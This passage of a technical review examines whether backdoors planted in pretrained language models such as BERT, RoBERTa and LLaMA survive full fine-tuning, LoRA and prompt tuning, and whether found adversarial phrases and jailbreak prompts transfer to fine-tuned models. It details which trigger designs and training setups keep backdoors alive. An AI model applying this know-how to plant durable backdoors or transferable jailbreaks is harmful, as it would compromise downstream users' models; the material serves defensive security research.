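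However, when Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 108,000 AG News articles, triggers of this design still produced their usual labels on 95% to 98% of inputs. The two teams used different pretrained models and trained their own backdoors, and either difference could have affected the results. The RoBERTa results still show that the output for a triggered input can change substantially under conventional fine-tuning.

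### More text does more damage than more passes

Shen and colleagues tested how the amount of fine-tuning data affects a backdoor. They planted nine triggers in one BERT model and fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews, doubling the number each time. With small training sets, most triggers needed about as many insertions as before. From 128,000 reviews, most began to need more, and some had largely lost their effect. At 512,000, the attack no longer worked.

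Repeating the same data had much less effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the model for 25 passes and tested the triggers after each, the number of insertions rose gradually and then levelled off. With their usual training set of 8,000 reviews, 25 passes amount to 200,000 training examples, which is more than the single pass over 128,000 reviews that had begun to weaken the triggers. The number of updates therefore cannot be the whole cause.

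The size of the model's errors may explain this. Accuracy was above 94% after the first pass and then stayed between 94% and 95%, so later passes mostly repeated reviews that the model already classified correctly, which produced small errors and therefore small updates. The model makes new mistakes on new reviews, and correcting them keeps changing the weights. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that extra passes add no information, while a larger dataset keeps updating the model.

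How well a trigger survives also depends on which reviews the model is fine-tuned on. With 8,000 reviews, a book title used as a trigger needed nearly twice as many insertions as an emoticon, but with 16,000, the emoticon needed far more. The researchers suspect that the different samples pushed the weights in different directions and so damaged different triggers.

The limit of 512,000 reviews does not apply to other tasks. Du and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored BERT models on several large datasets, making three passes over each. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that received the trigger's usual label, averaged over triggers.

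| Task | Training texts | Labels | No backdoor | Design by Zhang and colleagues | Design by Shen and colleagues | Design by Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60,614 | 2 | 9.6% | 11.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| AG News | 108,000 | 4 | 4.4% | 38.7% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Yahoo question topics | 126,000 | 10 | 3.6% | 20.0% | 36.7% | 56.1% |
| DBpedia article types | 504,000 | 14 | 0.3% | 3.7% | 65.8% | 81.2% |
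| Yelp star ratings | 585,000 | 5 | 10.0% | 37.3% | 97.2% | 95.1% |

The two stronger backdoors survived fine-tuning on Yelp, the largest dataset, almost intact. They weakened much more on Yahoo, which has about a fifth as many texts, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the damage. The comparison doesn't isolate a cause, because the Yahoo and DBpedia models carried 15 triggers, compared with six in the Yelp model, and both tasks have more labels. With more labels, there are more decision boundaries that a triggered output can cross if it drifts.

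In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate on BERT fell significantly as the learning rate rose, on all three language tasks. This would be expected if the damage is a side effect of fine-tuning, because a larger step moves every weight further for the same error, including weights that the trigger depends on. A higher learning rate also takes training further from kernel behaviour. The researchers suggested a high learning rate as a possible defence, but found that it could harm accuracy on clean inputs. Their image network was less sensitive to the learning rate than BERT was.

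### Triggers that the user's task also needs

Zhang and colleagues noticed that one of their six triggers did worse than the others, and suspected that it resembled words in the fine-tuning data. To test this, they sorted the vocabulary into four levels. Level 1 contained the tokens that occur in the data. Level 2 contained the tokens whose input vectors are most similar to those in level 1, and levels 3 and 4 contained progressively less similar tokens. They drew six tokens at random from each level and used them as triggers.

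Level 1 triggers did far worse than the rest, with an average success rate below 20% on Enron. The averages rose with each level, and the results became more consistent. Fine-tuning can directly correct the model's response to a trigger that occurs in ordinary training examples, and some of the correction carries over to a trigger that is only similar to words in those examples.

Shen and colleagues then found that a trigger can survive fine-tuning even when it occurs in the data. They planted common words as triggers and fine-tuned on 8,000 Amazon reviews. "The" occurred 40,124 times in those reviews but still needed only 1.72 insertions to flip a prediction, while "useful" occurred 128 times and needed 3.46. The classifier had normal accuracy on clean reviews, so "the" was clearly not setting off the backdoor every time it appeared. They found that the model gave the planted output only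 when a text contained "the" often enough, which ordinary reviews seldom did.

A second experiment compared words that express an opinion with words that don't:

| Trigger | Kind of word | Occurrences in the reviews | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | Positive | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| love | Positive | 1,303 | 4.75 |
| best | Positive | 1,215 | 3.20 |
| bad | Negative | 931 | 14.8 |
| waste | Negative | 536 | 4.32 |
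| disappointed | Negative | 492 | 2.58 |
| one | Neutral | 3,969 | 4.28 |
| can | Neutral | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| have | Neutral | 1,483 | 3.07 |

"Bad" and "great" faded most. A sentiment classifier has to use these words, so fine-tuning is likely to change their vectors or the attention the model gives them. "Can" is almost useless for classifying a review, so fine-tuning probably does little to change how the model treats it. Within each group of opinion words, the more frequent words also faded more, but the neutral words show no such pattern.

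The figures for single words deserve some caution because each trigger had its own target vector, and in a separate test the choice of vector affected the number of insertions needed more than the choice of word did. That fits the earlier geometry, in which a small shift can push a target close to the decision boundary across it. Opinion words also affect the prediction through their ordinary meaning. If the planted vector for "bad" happened to produce "positive", every extra "bad" would also add negative evidence and work against the trigger, so the count would be high even if the backdoor were undamaged.

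The two studies are compatible if whether a backdoor survives depends on how the task uses the trigger word. A random word from the Enron emails may well help separate spam from ordinary mail, in which case fine-tuning would tend to change the model's response to it.

### Where in the model the backdoor sits

A natural guess is that the backdoor resides in the trigger's word vector, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the model. Shen and colleagues ruled this out by swapping parts between a clean BERT and a backdoored one. The first hybrid combined the clean model's word vectors with the backdoored model's encoder, the stack of transformer layers that processes them. The second combined the backdoored word vectors with the clean encoder. The researchers ran 200 clean and 200 triggered texts through all four models and compared the outputs by cosine similarity. For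 triggered texts, the results were:

| Hybrid | Similarity to the backdoored model | Similarity to the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean word vectors, backdoored encoder | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Backdoored word vectors, clean encoder | −0.02 | 0.97 |

The backdoored encoder produced the planted output even with clean word vectors, and the clean encoder never did. On clean texts, the similarity between all the models' outputs was at least 0.97.

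The word vector still matters to the backdoor's survival, because the encoder has to recognise the trigger from it. The clean vectors in the swap test were evidently close enough to the ones the encoder had learned from, but if fine-tuning moved the vector for "bad" much further, the encoder might no longer recognise it. The test shows where the attacker's training put the backdoor, but not which part fine-tuning damages first.

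The researchers traced the response through the encoder's attention, using a short trigger that BERT splits into two pieces. In the first three layers, the first piece drew on the second. From the seventh layer to the twelfth, the CLS token attended strongly to the first piece, which it barely did in the clean model. Inserting only the first piece had no effect, however many copies they used. The backdoor thus depended on a sequence of steps in different layers, each of which had to work. Kim and colleagues found unusually high attention to triggers under several other attacks of this kind, though the pattern varied between layers and texts.

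If the steps lie in different layers, fine-tuning should affect them differently, because it usually changes the upper layers most. Du and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared attacks that plant a backdoor with labelled SST-2 data. The attack by Kurita and colleagues succeeded on 40.1% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning on IMDB and 27.7% after fine-tuning on Enron. An extension of that attack, which also trains the backdoor into the lower layers, succeeded on 98.3% in both cases. The extension also used a different trigger, so the layers may not explain the whole gap.

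*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares how well three kinds of backdoor in an image classifier survive fine-tuning. The researchers took a model for German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian signs. A backdoor learned from poisoned training images faded slowly. One that an attacker had written into the weights by hand disappeared after a single pass. One built into the network's structure remained throughout, because fine-tuning changes the weights, not the structure.

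### What training touches

A model with two weights shows how a trigger can survive large changes, and how it can fail without any damage to the backdoor. Let the score of a review be

$$f = a\,s + b\,t,$$

where $s$ is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and $t$ is the number of triggers in it. A score above zero means "positive". Suppose the attacker delivers a model with $a = 1$ and $b = -5$. A positive review with one trigger scores −4, so the classifier calls it negative.

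The user now fine-tunes on clean reviews. The gradient for $b$ is the model's error multiplied by $t$, which is zero in every clean review, so $b$ never changes. The gradient for $a$ is not zero, and $a$ grows. At $a = 3$, the triggered review scores −2 and the attack still works. At $a = 6$, it scores 1 and the attack fails, although $b$ has not changed. Adding a second copy of the trigger lowers the score to −4, and the attack works again.

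Real networks are messier than this example, but it matches several of the findings. Fine-tuning can strengthen the evidence from ordinary words until a single trigger no longer outweighs it, which would explain why fine-tuned models often need several insertions. Zhang and colleagues found that a second trigger raised the attack's success rate on BERT for the negative SST-2 label from 93.0% to 96.5%, and five triggers raised it to 97.5%. A low success rate with one trigger therefore doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

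The backdoor can also fail if $b$ itself changes, which requires training examples that make $t$ nonzero. This happens when the user's data contain the trigger and the task depends on it, or when an ordinary word partly activates the same computation. More varied training text is more likely to include such words, which may be why additional reviews damaged the backdoor more than additional passes over the same ones.

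*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a simplified model without a backdoor. If a skill depends on specialised features that do not vary in the new training data, the gradients have no component along those features and the skill persists. Fine-tuning can erase a skill that was built by adjusting features the new data also use. A planted trigger resembles the first case if the attacker's training gave it its own computation, and the second if it shares a computation with the user's task.

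Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), who study image models, argue in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* that earlier backdoors are easy to erase because their triggers never occur in the user's data, so nothing in fine-tuning reinforces them. Zhang and colleagues had argued that the same absence protects backdoors, because nothing corrects them. Both effects are possible. The absence protects a backdoor when ordinary inputs share little of the trigger's computation. Otherwise, the response to the trigger drifts as fine-tuning changes the shared computation, and no training example restores it.

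Isolation can stop a backdoor from carrying over in distillation, where a user trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that conventional backdoors in image classifiers worked almost perfectly in the original model, but their success rate fell to almost zero in a second model distilled on clean images. The channels responsible for the backdoor contributed very little when the original model processed clean images, so the second model had almost nothing to copy. In fine-tuning, where the user keeps the original weights, the same inactivity would shield those channels from the gradient.

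Average drift on clean inputs can't show whether training has changed how the model processes the trigger. In the two-weight model, the drift would reflect the growth of $a$ but not any change in $b$.

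## Does a backdoor survive a different prompt, or training of only part of the model?

A backdoor can fail even if the model's weights never change, because the template is part of the input. The mask embedding depends on the words around the masked slot, and the attacker doesn't know which words a user will put there. For a triggered input $x^*$ in a template $T$, the gap between the mask embedding and the target embedding $v$ has two parts:

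$$h_{\theta_1}(T(x^*)) - v = \big[h_{\theta_0}(T(x^*)) - v\big] + \big[h_{\theta_1}(T(x^*)) - h_{\theta_0}(T(x^*))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the backdoored model's weights before fine-tuning, and $\theta_1$ is its weights after. The first bracket is how far the model misses the target in this template before fine-tuning, and the second is the drift caused by fine-tuning. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning in the same template measures only this drift.

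In the earlier two-dimensional example, the label-word difference was $w = (2, 1)$ and the target embedding was (3, −1), which gave a product of 5 and the label "positive". Suppose the backdoored model outputs (2.8, −1) with one template and (0.3, −0.9) with another. The products are 4.6 and −0.3, so the trigger produces "positive" with the first template and "negative" with the second, even though the model's weights are the same.

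### Handwritten and automatically found prompts

Mei and colleagues reran the attack by Xu and colleagues with both handwritten prompts and prompts found by automated search. They compared it with their own attack, NOTABLE, which ties a trigger to words with a positive or negative meaning rather than to a fixed vector. They planted both backdoors in BERT-base and trained each classifier on 5,000 to 10,000 clean examples, far more than in the few-shot experiments. The table gives success rates by their stricter count, which includes only cases where the classifier gives the intended wrong label. The last column shows the rate for NOTABLE's trigger on a model with no backdoor.

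| Task | Xu and colleagues, handwritten | Xu and colleagues, automatic | NOTABLE, handwritten | NOTABLE, automatic | No backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.5% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.2% |
| BoolQ | 80.1% | 15.3% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 9.3% |
| Toxic tweets | 93.5% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 9.2% |

On BoolQ, the older backdoor with an automatic prompt did little better than no backdoor. The classifier was about as accurate on clean inputs with either prompt, at 65.5% with the handwritten one and 65.0% with the automatic one. The result fits Xu and colleagues' expectation that their backdoor would work most reliably with templates in ordinary language.

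The trigger may still have worked despite the 15.3% score. If the new prompt moved the trigger's output across the decision boundary, the trigger would reliably produce the other label. Its score would then fall towards zero, but an attacker who noticed the switch could still use it. Mei and colleagues did not report how often the triggers produced the other label.

A test by Wei and colleagues gives some support to this reading. They planted Xu and colleagues' backdoor in four BERT and RoBERTa models, froze the weights and trained only prompt vectors at the input, a method called P-tuning. Any failure would therefore have come from the prompt. On six tasks, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of inputs in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and task, including all four on BoolQ. In the other four, all on Enron emails, it succeeded on 76% to 92% of inputs.

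But Wei and colleagues used the any-trigger rule, under which a trigger that switched labels could still count. P-tuning also started from handwritten prompts, and the learned vectors may still have resembled them. The two studies are compatible if a new prompt often changes which label a trigger produces but rarely stops all six triggers from working.

### Does the older backdoor sit in the embeddings?

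Mei and colleagues attribute their results to where each backdoor is located. They argue that the older attack poisons the embeddings, which a new prompt easily disturbs, whereas NOTABLE ties the trigger to its target words inside the encoder.

The researchers planted NOTABLE again with part of the model frozen during the attacker's training. With the word vectors frozen, the attack still succeeded on at least 99.5% of triggered inputs on SST-2, IMDB and toxic tweets. With the encoder frozen, its success rate fell to 35.0%, 13.7% and 14.6% respectively. NOTABLE therefore needs changes to the encoder. The researchers did not run the same test on the older backdoor, so they did not measure which part of the model it depends on.

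Other evidence suggests that the older backdoor is also in the encoder. The encoder computes the mask embedding rather than reading it from the embedding layer, and the attacker's training can change every weight that contributes to it. Shen and colleagues used their swap test to locate a similar fixed-vector backdoor in BERT's encoder. Kim and colleagues found that, in backdoored RoBERTa classifiers, the outputs of the upper layers most resembled the planted vector, as one would expect if the encoder builds up its response to the trigger step by step.

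NOTABLE's choice of target may explain its advantage better than the location of its backdoor. A mask embedding that gives a high score to "good" will usually also give a high score to "great", because the two words have similar vectors. If a user's label words resemble the attacker's target words, the trigger should keep its label in many different templates. A fixed vector of 1s and −1s has no such connection to the meaning of the label words, so it can easily lie close to the decision boundary. An automatic search can also choose new label words, which moves the boundary.

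The choice of target words affected NOTABLE's results. Two variants trained with different sets had success rates ranging from 67.8% to 100% on the three tasks, although both could change the encoder.

NOTABLE also worked after fine-tuning without a prompt, which uses no label words, so similar words can't be the whole explanation. Each of eight triggers succeeded on at least 98.5% of inputs from SST-2, IMDB and the toxic tweets. The triggers must have changed how the model represented the whole text, not only the word it predicted at the masked slot.

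The comparison also favoured NOTABLE because Mei and colleagues planted its backdoor using Yelp reviews and passages from a question-answering dataset, which resemble the test tasks more than the plain text that Xu and colleagues used.

### When the pretrained weights stay frozen

Wei and colleagues also tested P-tuning v2, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains prompt vectors at every layer, as in the study of drift under prompt tuning. It trains 0.1% to 3% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, compared with about 0.01% for P-tuning.

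Under P-tuning v2, the attacks exceeded 99% success in only 19 of 48 settings. In RoBERTa-large, Shen and colleagues' design succeeded on 26.6% of Enron emails, and Zhang and colleagues' on 13.1%. Both rates are low even though the scoring rule allows six attempts and P-tuning v2 left the pretrained weights unchanged. The comparison with P-tuning is loose because the researchers tested different backdoors under the two methods.

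The backdoor survived much better when Kim and colleagues trained small parts added to RoBERTa-base. They tried LoRA, prefix tuning and adapters, which are small layers inserted between the model's own. LoRA's added matrices amounted to 0.47% of the model's parameters. On SST-2, AG News and a hate speech dataset, the backdoor designed by Shen and colleagues scored 100% in all nine combinations of method and task when success with any of six triggers counted. On a stricter measure, the average success at producing a specific label, it scored between 91% and almost 100%.

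Prefix tuning also trains vectors at every layer, so the number of layers a method acts on doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. The task may matter more. On AG News, the only task both teams used, Wei and colleagues also measured 98.1% for this backdoor in RoBERTa-base.

In Kim and colleagues' results, how well another attack, BadPre, appears to survive depends on the scoring rule. BadPre trains the model to predict wrong words when a trigger is present, rather than to produce a fixed vector. With adapters, its success rate for the label it produced best was 100% on SST-2 and 98.6% on AG News, but its any-trigger success rate was only 51% and 77%. Triggers that all produce the same label would give this pattern, because their any-trigger rate can't go much above 50% in a balanced two-class task or 75% in a four-class one.

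### Full fine-tuning usually removes more than LoRA

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) compared these methods with full fine-tuning in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They planted backdoors in BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and the text-generating model LLaMA-7B, and made sure each attack worked at least 95% of the time before the user's training. They then trained the models on clean data in several ways and tested the triggers again.

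These backdoors target a label rather than a fixed vector, so they don't directly test the argument by Xu and colleagues. In the setting below, the attacker knew the user's task but not the data, and used IMDB reviews as a substitute for SST-2. The figures are attack success rates on SST-2.

| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
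| BERT | Sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.9% |
| RoBERTa | Rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 43.8% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 66.3% |
| LLaMA | Rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

Full fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in every case, sometimes almost removing it, while LoRA and prompt tuning left it nearly intact. The difference was smaller when the trigger was of a third kind, a particular sentence structure. In RoBERTa, attacks with that trigger succeeded 58.5% of the time after full fine-tuning and 71.1% after LoRA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary training sentences sometimes have the same structure, which would let training correct the model's response to it.

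Averaged over the three kinds of trigger, attacks on RoBERTa succeeded 90.4% of the time after P-tuning and 58.8% after P-tuning v2. The researchers attribute the lower rates under P-tuning v2 to its larger number of trainable parameters. This comparison is cleaner than the one by Wei and colleagues because it uses the same backdoors for both methods.

The attacker's data could matter as much as the user's training method. After full fine-tuning of LLaMA, the sentence trigger's success rate was 14.2% when the attacker had planted it with the IMDB reviews and 99.7% when the attacker had used the user's own data. Zhao and colleagues think fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite a backdoor when the two datasets match. The user's training then teaches the model little that it hasn't already learned.

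On CoLA, a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, full fine-tuning did not seem to weaken the backdoor. The word and sentence triggers still succeeded at least 98% of the time in all three models. These rates may overstate how well the backdoor survived, because the attacker's target was label 0, which in CoLA means "ungrammatical", and inserting a stray word can make a sentence ungrammatical. A classifier with no backdoor might therefore give many triggered sentences the same label, but Zhao and colleagues did not report that baseline.

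### Why LoRA leaves the backdoor in place

A common explanation is that LoRA's updates have low rank, meaning that they can change a weight matrix in only a few directions. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the size and direction of the updates matter more. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + s\,\Delta W,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the product of two small trained matrices and $s$ is a scaling factor that the user sets. Luong and Chen analyse a linear classifier and conclude that the update overrides the backdoor if

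$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the strength of the backdoor, $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean inputs, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is how much the trigger can interfere with that effect. The two $\sigma$ terms are the largest singular values of $W$ and $\Delta W$, which measure the most that each matrix can stretch a vector. (The paper's assumption gives only a minimum for $\rho_{\text{bd}}$, but the proof needs a maximum. The formula is correct if $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoor's actual strength.)

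Suppose the backdoor's strength is 0.5, the difference $\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}$ is 0.25, and the pretrained matrix can stretch a vector 20 times as much as the update can. The scaling factor would then have to exceed 40, whereas Luong and Chen's standard setting for BERT and RoBERTa was 2.

In this account, the update outweighs the response to the trigger without repairing it, as ordinary evidence did in the earlier model with two weights. Luong and Chen tested this by enlarging LoRA's update to LLaMA after training. As the update grew, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, but very large scaling also reduced clean accuracy.

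They think LoRA's updates are weak partly because the backdoored model is already good at the task. One BERT model they backdoored using film reviews classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any fine-tuning. This resembles the argument that a good template keeps fine-tuning from changing a model much. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with the same type of model, trigger and datasets, where the model was similarly good at the task beforehand, the attack succeeded 92.6% of the time after LoRA and only 43.2% after full fine-tuning. This is a reason to doubt that a good template is enough to preserve a backdoor when the user trains all the weights.

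Luong and Chen also tested three LoRA variants, PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA. For the rare-word trigger in BERT on SST-2, success rates were 42.6%, 56.1% and 35.1%, all lower than the 77.6% after full fine-tuning. Low-rank training can therefore still weaken a backdoor. But with the sentence trigger in the same model, all three left the success rate above 99%.

They took their figures for ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning from Zhao and colleagues, so those figures don't independently confirm the gap between the two methods. For the variants, they ran several trials and reported the best result, which may make the variants look better at removing backdoors than they usually are.

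### When the added part carries the backdoor

In all these experiments, the attacker tampers with the pretrained model and the user's training is clean. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) instead studies an attack by the company that does the training. A customer sends the company a few labelled examples and pays for a finished classifier. The company starts from a clean pretrained model and plants the backdoor while training the prompt vectors, a step that can also change the model's weights. Because it has the customer's examples, it can choose triggers that suit the task and aim them at a particular label.

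This attacker's main difficulty is the small amount of data. When Cai and colleagues tried four older backdoor methods on a task with 32 training examples, adding more poisoned examples made the attacks more successful but greatly reduced clean accuracy. They designed BadPrompt to avoid that drop in accuracy. Its success is little evidence of whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, because the customer uses the classifier as delivered.

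Wei and colleagues doubt that this threat is realistic for prompt tuning, since users can easily train prompt vectors themselves. But people do download other small trained components. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and that users often merge them into a model after only a brief check. It also reports that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in such an adapter, so a user could start from a clean pretrained model and still end up with a backdoored one.

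Mei and colleagues retrained BadPrompt models on clean data, as a recipient might. In RoBERTa-large, the attack then succeeded on 60.2% of triggered inputs for SST-2, 49.1% for BoolQ and 65.9% for toxic tweets, compared with 99.5%, 88.0% and 99.9% for NOTABLE. They attribute BadPrompt's lower rates to its triggers, which it fits to the words in one dataset and which work less well when the new data contain different words.

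## Do attacks found in an unmodified pretrained model transfer in the same way?

Phrases found in an ordinary pretrained model can mislead classifiers built from it, but they work less often than planted triggers and get weaker with more training examples.

Xu and colleagues tested such phrases on the same six tasks they used for their planted backdoor. They expected phrases that disrupt a pretrained model's predictions of masked words to disrupt a prompt-based classifier too, because the classifier also predicts a masked word. They searched RoBERTa-large for short phrases that minimized the probability of the correct masked word across many Wikipedia sentences. Wallace and colleagues had searched for phrases that made a finished classifier produce a chosen label, but this search needed no classifier, task or label. Many of the resulting phrases looked like leftovers from web pages, such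 as menu labels and scraps of code. Xu and colleagues think the pretraining text contained such leftovers and RoBERTa learned spurious associations with them.

They inserted the phrases into the inputs of few-shot classifiers and counted an attack as successful if any of three phrases changed a correct prediction. The phrases in the best set were five tokens long. The table shows that set's success rates, averaged over four templates, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column shows the results for the same phrases on classifiers built from BERT-large.

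| Task | Random phrases, RoBERTa | Found phrases, RoBERTa | Found phrases, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 17.7% | 36.0% (21.2) | 38.3% |
| Fake news | 12.8% | 61.8% (23.9) | 47.7% |
| Hate speech | 29.2% | 51.1% (17.4) | 47.6% |
| IMDB | 8.1% | 43.7% (7.4) | 18.6% |
| SST | 33.0% | 62.6% (21.6) | 49.4% |
| AG News | 5.6% | 43.9% (38.3) | 45.9% |
| Average | 17.7% | 49.9% | 41.3% |

The averages combine very different results from different templates. On AG News, the spread implies that the phrases changed fewer than 25% of correct predictions with at least one template and more than 75% with another.

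In a two-class task, phrases that always produce the same label can also have a success rate near 50%, so the success rates alone don't measure how strongly each phrase affects the prediction.

The attack phrases were less effective with worded templates than with null templates. This does not fit well with the idea that the attack works because fine-tuning leaves the model close to its pretrained state. In the kernel experiments, the linear theory matched training better with "It was ____." than with a null template, which suggests that a worded template should preserve the flaw better. Perhaps the extra words make the classifier more confident in the correct label, so a phrase is less likely to change its prediction.

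The results on BERT raise a similar doubt. A set of three-token phrases found on RoBERTa succeeded 36.0% of the time on that model and 38.7% on BERT. The two models have separate weights, so weights that survive fine-tuning can't explain why the phrases also work on BERT. The models have similar designs and pretraining data, so they may have learned the same flaw independently. Xu and colleagues gave no figures for random phrases on BERT, so some of the successes there may just reflect the disturbance that any inserted words cause.

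More training examples made the phrases found in the unmodified model less successful, but the planted triggers worked about equally well with 8 and 128 examples per class.

Xu and Wang (2024) later got higher rates on the same six tasks in *LinkPrompt*, with a search that also favoured natural-sounding phrases. With the best setting for each task, the rate exceeded 70%, and it came close to 100% on AG News, SST-2 and IMDB. A typical phrase would do worse, because these figures are the best of several settings. Null and worded templates again gave very different results on four tasks, but not on fake news or fake reviews.

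Xu and Wang attribute the transfer to the similarity between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, a similarity they did not measure. But their phrases from RoBERTa also worked better than random ones on a fine-tuned Llama 2, and changed between 24% and 64% of the correct answers of GPT-3.5, which they had not fine-tuned. The 64% was for fake news, where GPT-3.5 was right only 54.9% of the time without any phrase, so its answers were close to guesses and probably easy to change.

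### The contrast with conventional fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues also looked for phrases that would transfer to conventional classifiers, which read the label from the CLS vector. They used RoBERTa to find phrases that moved this vector as far as possible, then tried them on the fine-tuned classifiers. Depending on the task, the five-token phrases changed 2.9% to 14.6% of correct predictions, with an average of 9.3%. Random phrases changed 2.6% to 11.0%, with an average of 7.0%. With three tokens, the found phrases did slightly worse than random ones, changing 4.0% of correct predictions compared with 4.8%.

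The researchers' plot shows that fine-tuning shifts the CLS vector drastically, and they conclude that this shift destroys the effect of the phrases. If they are right, the contrast would support the claim that prompt-based fine-tuning preserves attacks because it preserves representations.

But the same plot shows that inserting a phrase hardly moved the CLS vector in the first place, which leaves little effect for drift to destroy. (The plot can't rule out a modest effect, because the large shift from fine-tuning sets its scale and makes smaller movements hard to see.)

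The two searches also had different objectives. The first looked for phrases that made correct words less probable, and a prompt-based classifier compares word probabilities. The second looked for phrases that moved the CLS vector in any direction, but only movement along the difference between the class vectors can change a label. The class vectors did not exist during the search, because the user adds the classification layer later. A phrase could therefore move the CLS vector a long way without affecting the classifier, even if fine-tuning caused no drift.

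Random phrases were also more than twice as effective against prompt-based classifiers, averaging 17.7% for five tokens, so part of the contrast must come from a general sensitivity to inserted words. In the prompt-based tests, the phrase was between the text and the template, often very close to the masked slot.

Some planted backdoors survive conventional fine-tuning on full training sets, so drift of the CLS vector does not stop every attack. Freezing RoBERTa, training only the new layer and inserting the same phrases would be a cleaner test. Because the CLS vector could not drift, a failure would show that the phrases were too weak from the start. Trying the phrases from the masked-word search on conventional classifiers would also help by removing the difference in objectives.

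### Why found phrases need more stability

A planted trigger largely replaces the evidence in a text, while a found phrase usually has to outweigh it. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when its score is above zero, and a review scores 3. A planted trigger sets the score to −5 whatever the review contains. A found phrase lowers the score by 4, to −1, so both attacks work.

Suppose that fine-tuning on more examples makes the classifier more confident, and the review scores 6. The planted trigger still gives −5. The found phrase gives 2 and fails, although it lowers the score by as much as before. If fine-tuning had instead left the review at 3 but weakened both attacks by 1.5, the planted trigger would give −3.5 and still work, while the phrase would give 0.5 and fail.

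This explanation is a simplification, since planted triggers also become less effective in long texts, but it fits two results from Xu and colleagues. In their plots, found phrases moved the mask embedding less than planted triggers did, and more training data weakened only the found phrases. They did not measure how far either kind of attack pushed the embedding past the decision boundary, which would test the explanation directly.

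The way attacks are selected also makes them less likely to transfer. A search keeps the phrases that score best on one model, and some of them score well because of quirks in that model's weights. Fine-tuning can remove these quirks without affecting anything the user would notice.

Model owners face the same problem with fingerprints, which are prompts that draw a distinctive answer from a model and its descendants so that the owner can recognise a copy. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reviews several methods that search for such prompts in a finished model. According to *SRAF* (2025), a prompt optimised for a single model and question can overfit to them and become fragile when somebody fine-tunes or prunes the model. *SRAF* therefore optimises the fingerprint on several related models at once.

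The owner sometimes wants a small margin. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes prompts that make one word only slightly more probable than another, because other models might share a strong preference. The method also makes all other words much less probable, so that modest changes to the model don't lead it to choose a third word. It combines many prompts into one fingerprint, which should still work if a few of them fail.

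### From a chat model to its fine-tuned versions

Most later research on transfer concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested jailbreak phrases on 13 open models and found no consistent transfer, although some early results had suggested that a phrase found on one model would work on nearly any other. Phrases did not transfer reliably between the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight chat versions of Llama 2 in either direction. However, phrases found on the larger model raised its own rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, so there was little effect to transfer.

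Models trained on preferences between answers resisted the jailbreak phrases far better than models trained only to imitate safe answers. Meade and colleagues made one of the imitation-trained models themselves by fine-tuning the plain Llama 2 on responses from its chat version. On five sets of harmful requests without jailbreak phrases, this model gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time and the chat version never did. Yet when the phrases were added, the fine-tuned model was highly susceptible and the chat version much less so.

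*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack phrase that works on a model also works on its fine-tuned versions, which Meade and colleagues did not test. Tan's team fine-tuned each of eight chat models on five datasets covering general instructions, programming and mathematics, and searched for jailbreaks to 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often a standard search succeeded on the source model, how often the same prompts worked on both the source and its fine-tuned versions, and how often a new search succeeded on the fine-tuned versions.

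| Source model | Source | Same prompts, after fine-tuning | New search, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9.4% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 17.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30.0% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24.4% | 65.0% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72% | 39.6% | 70.2% |

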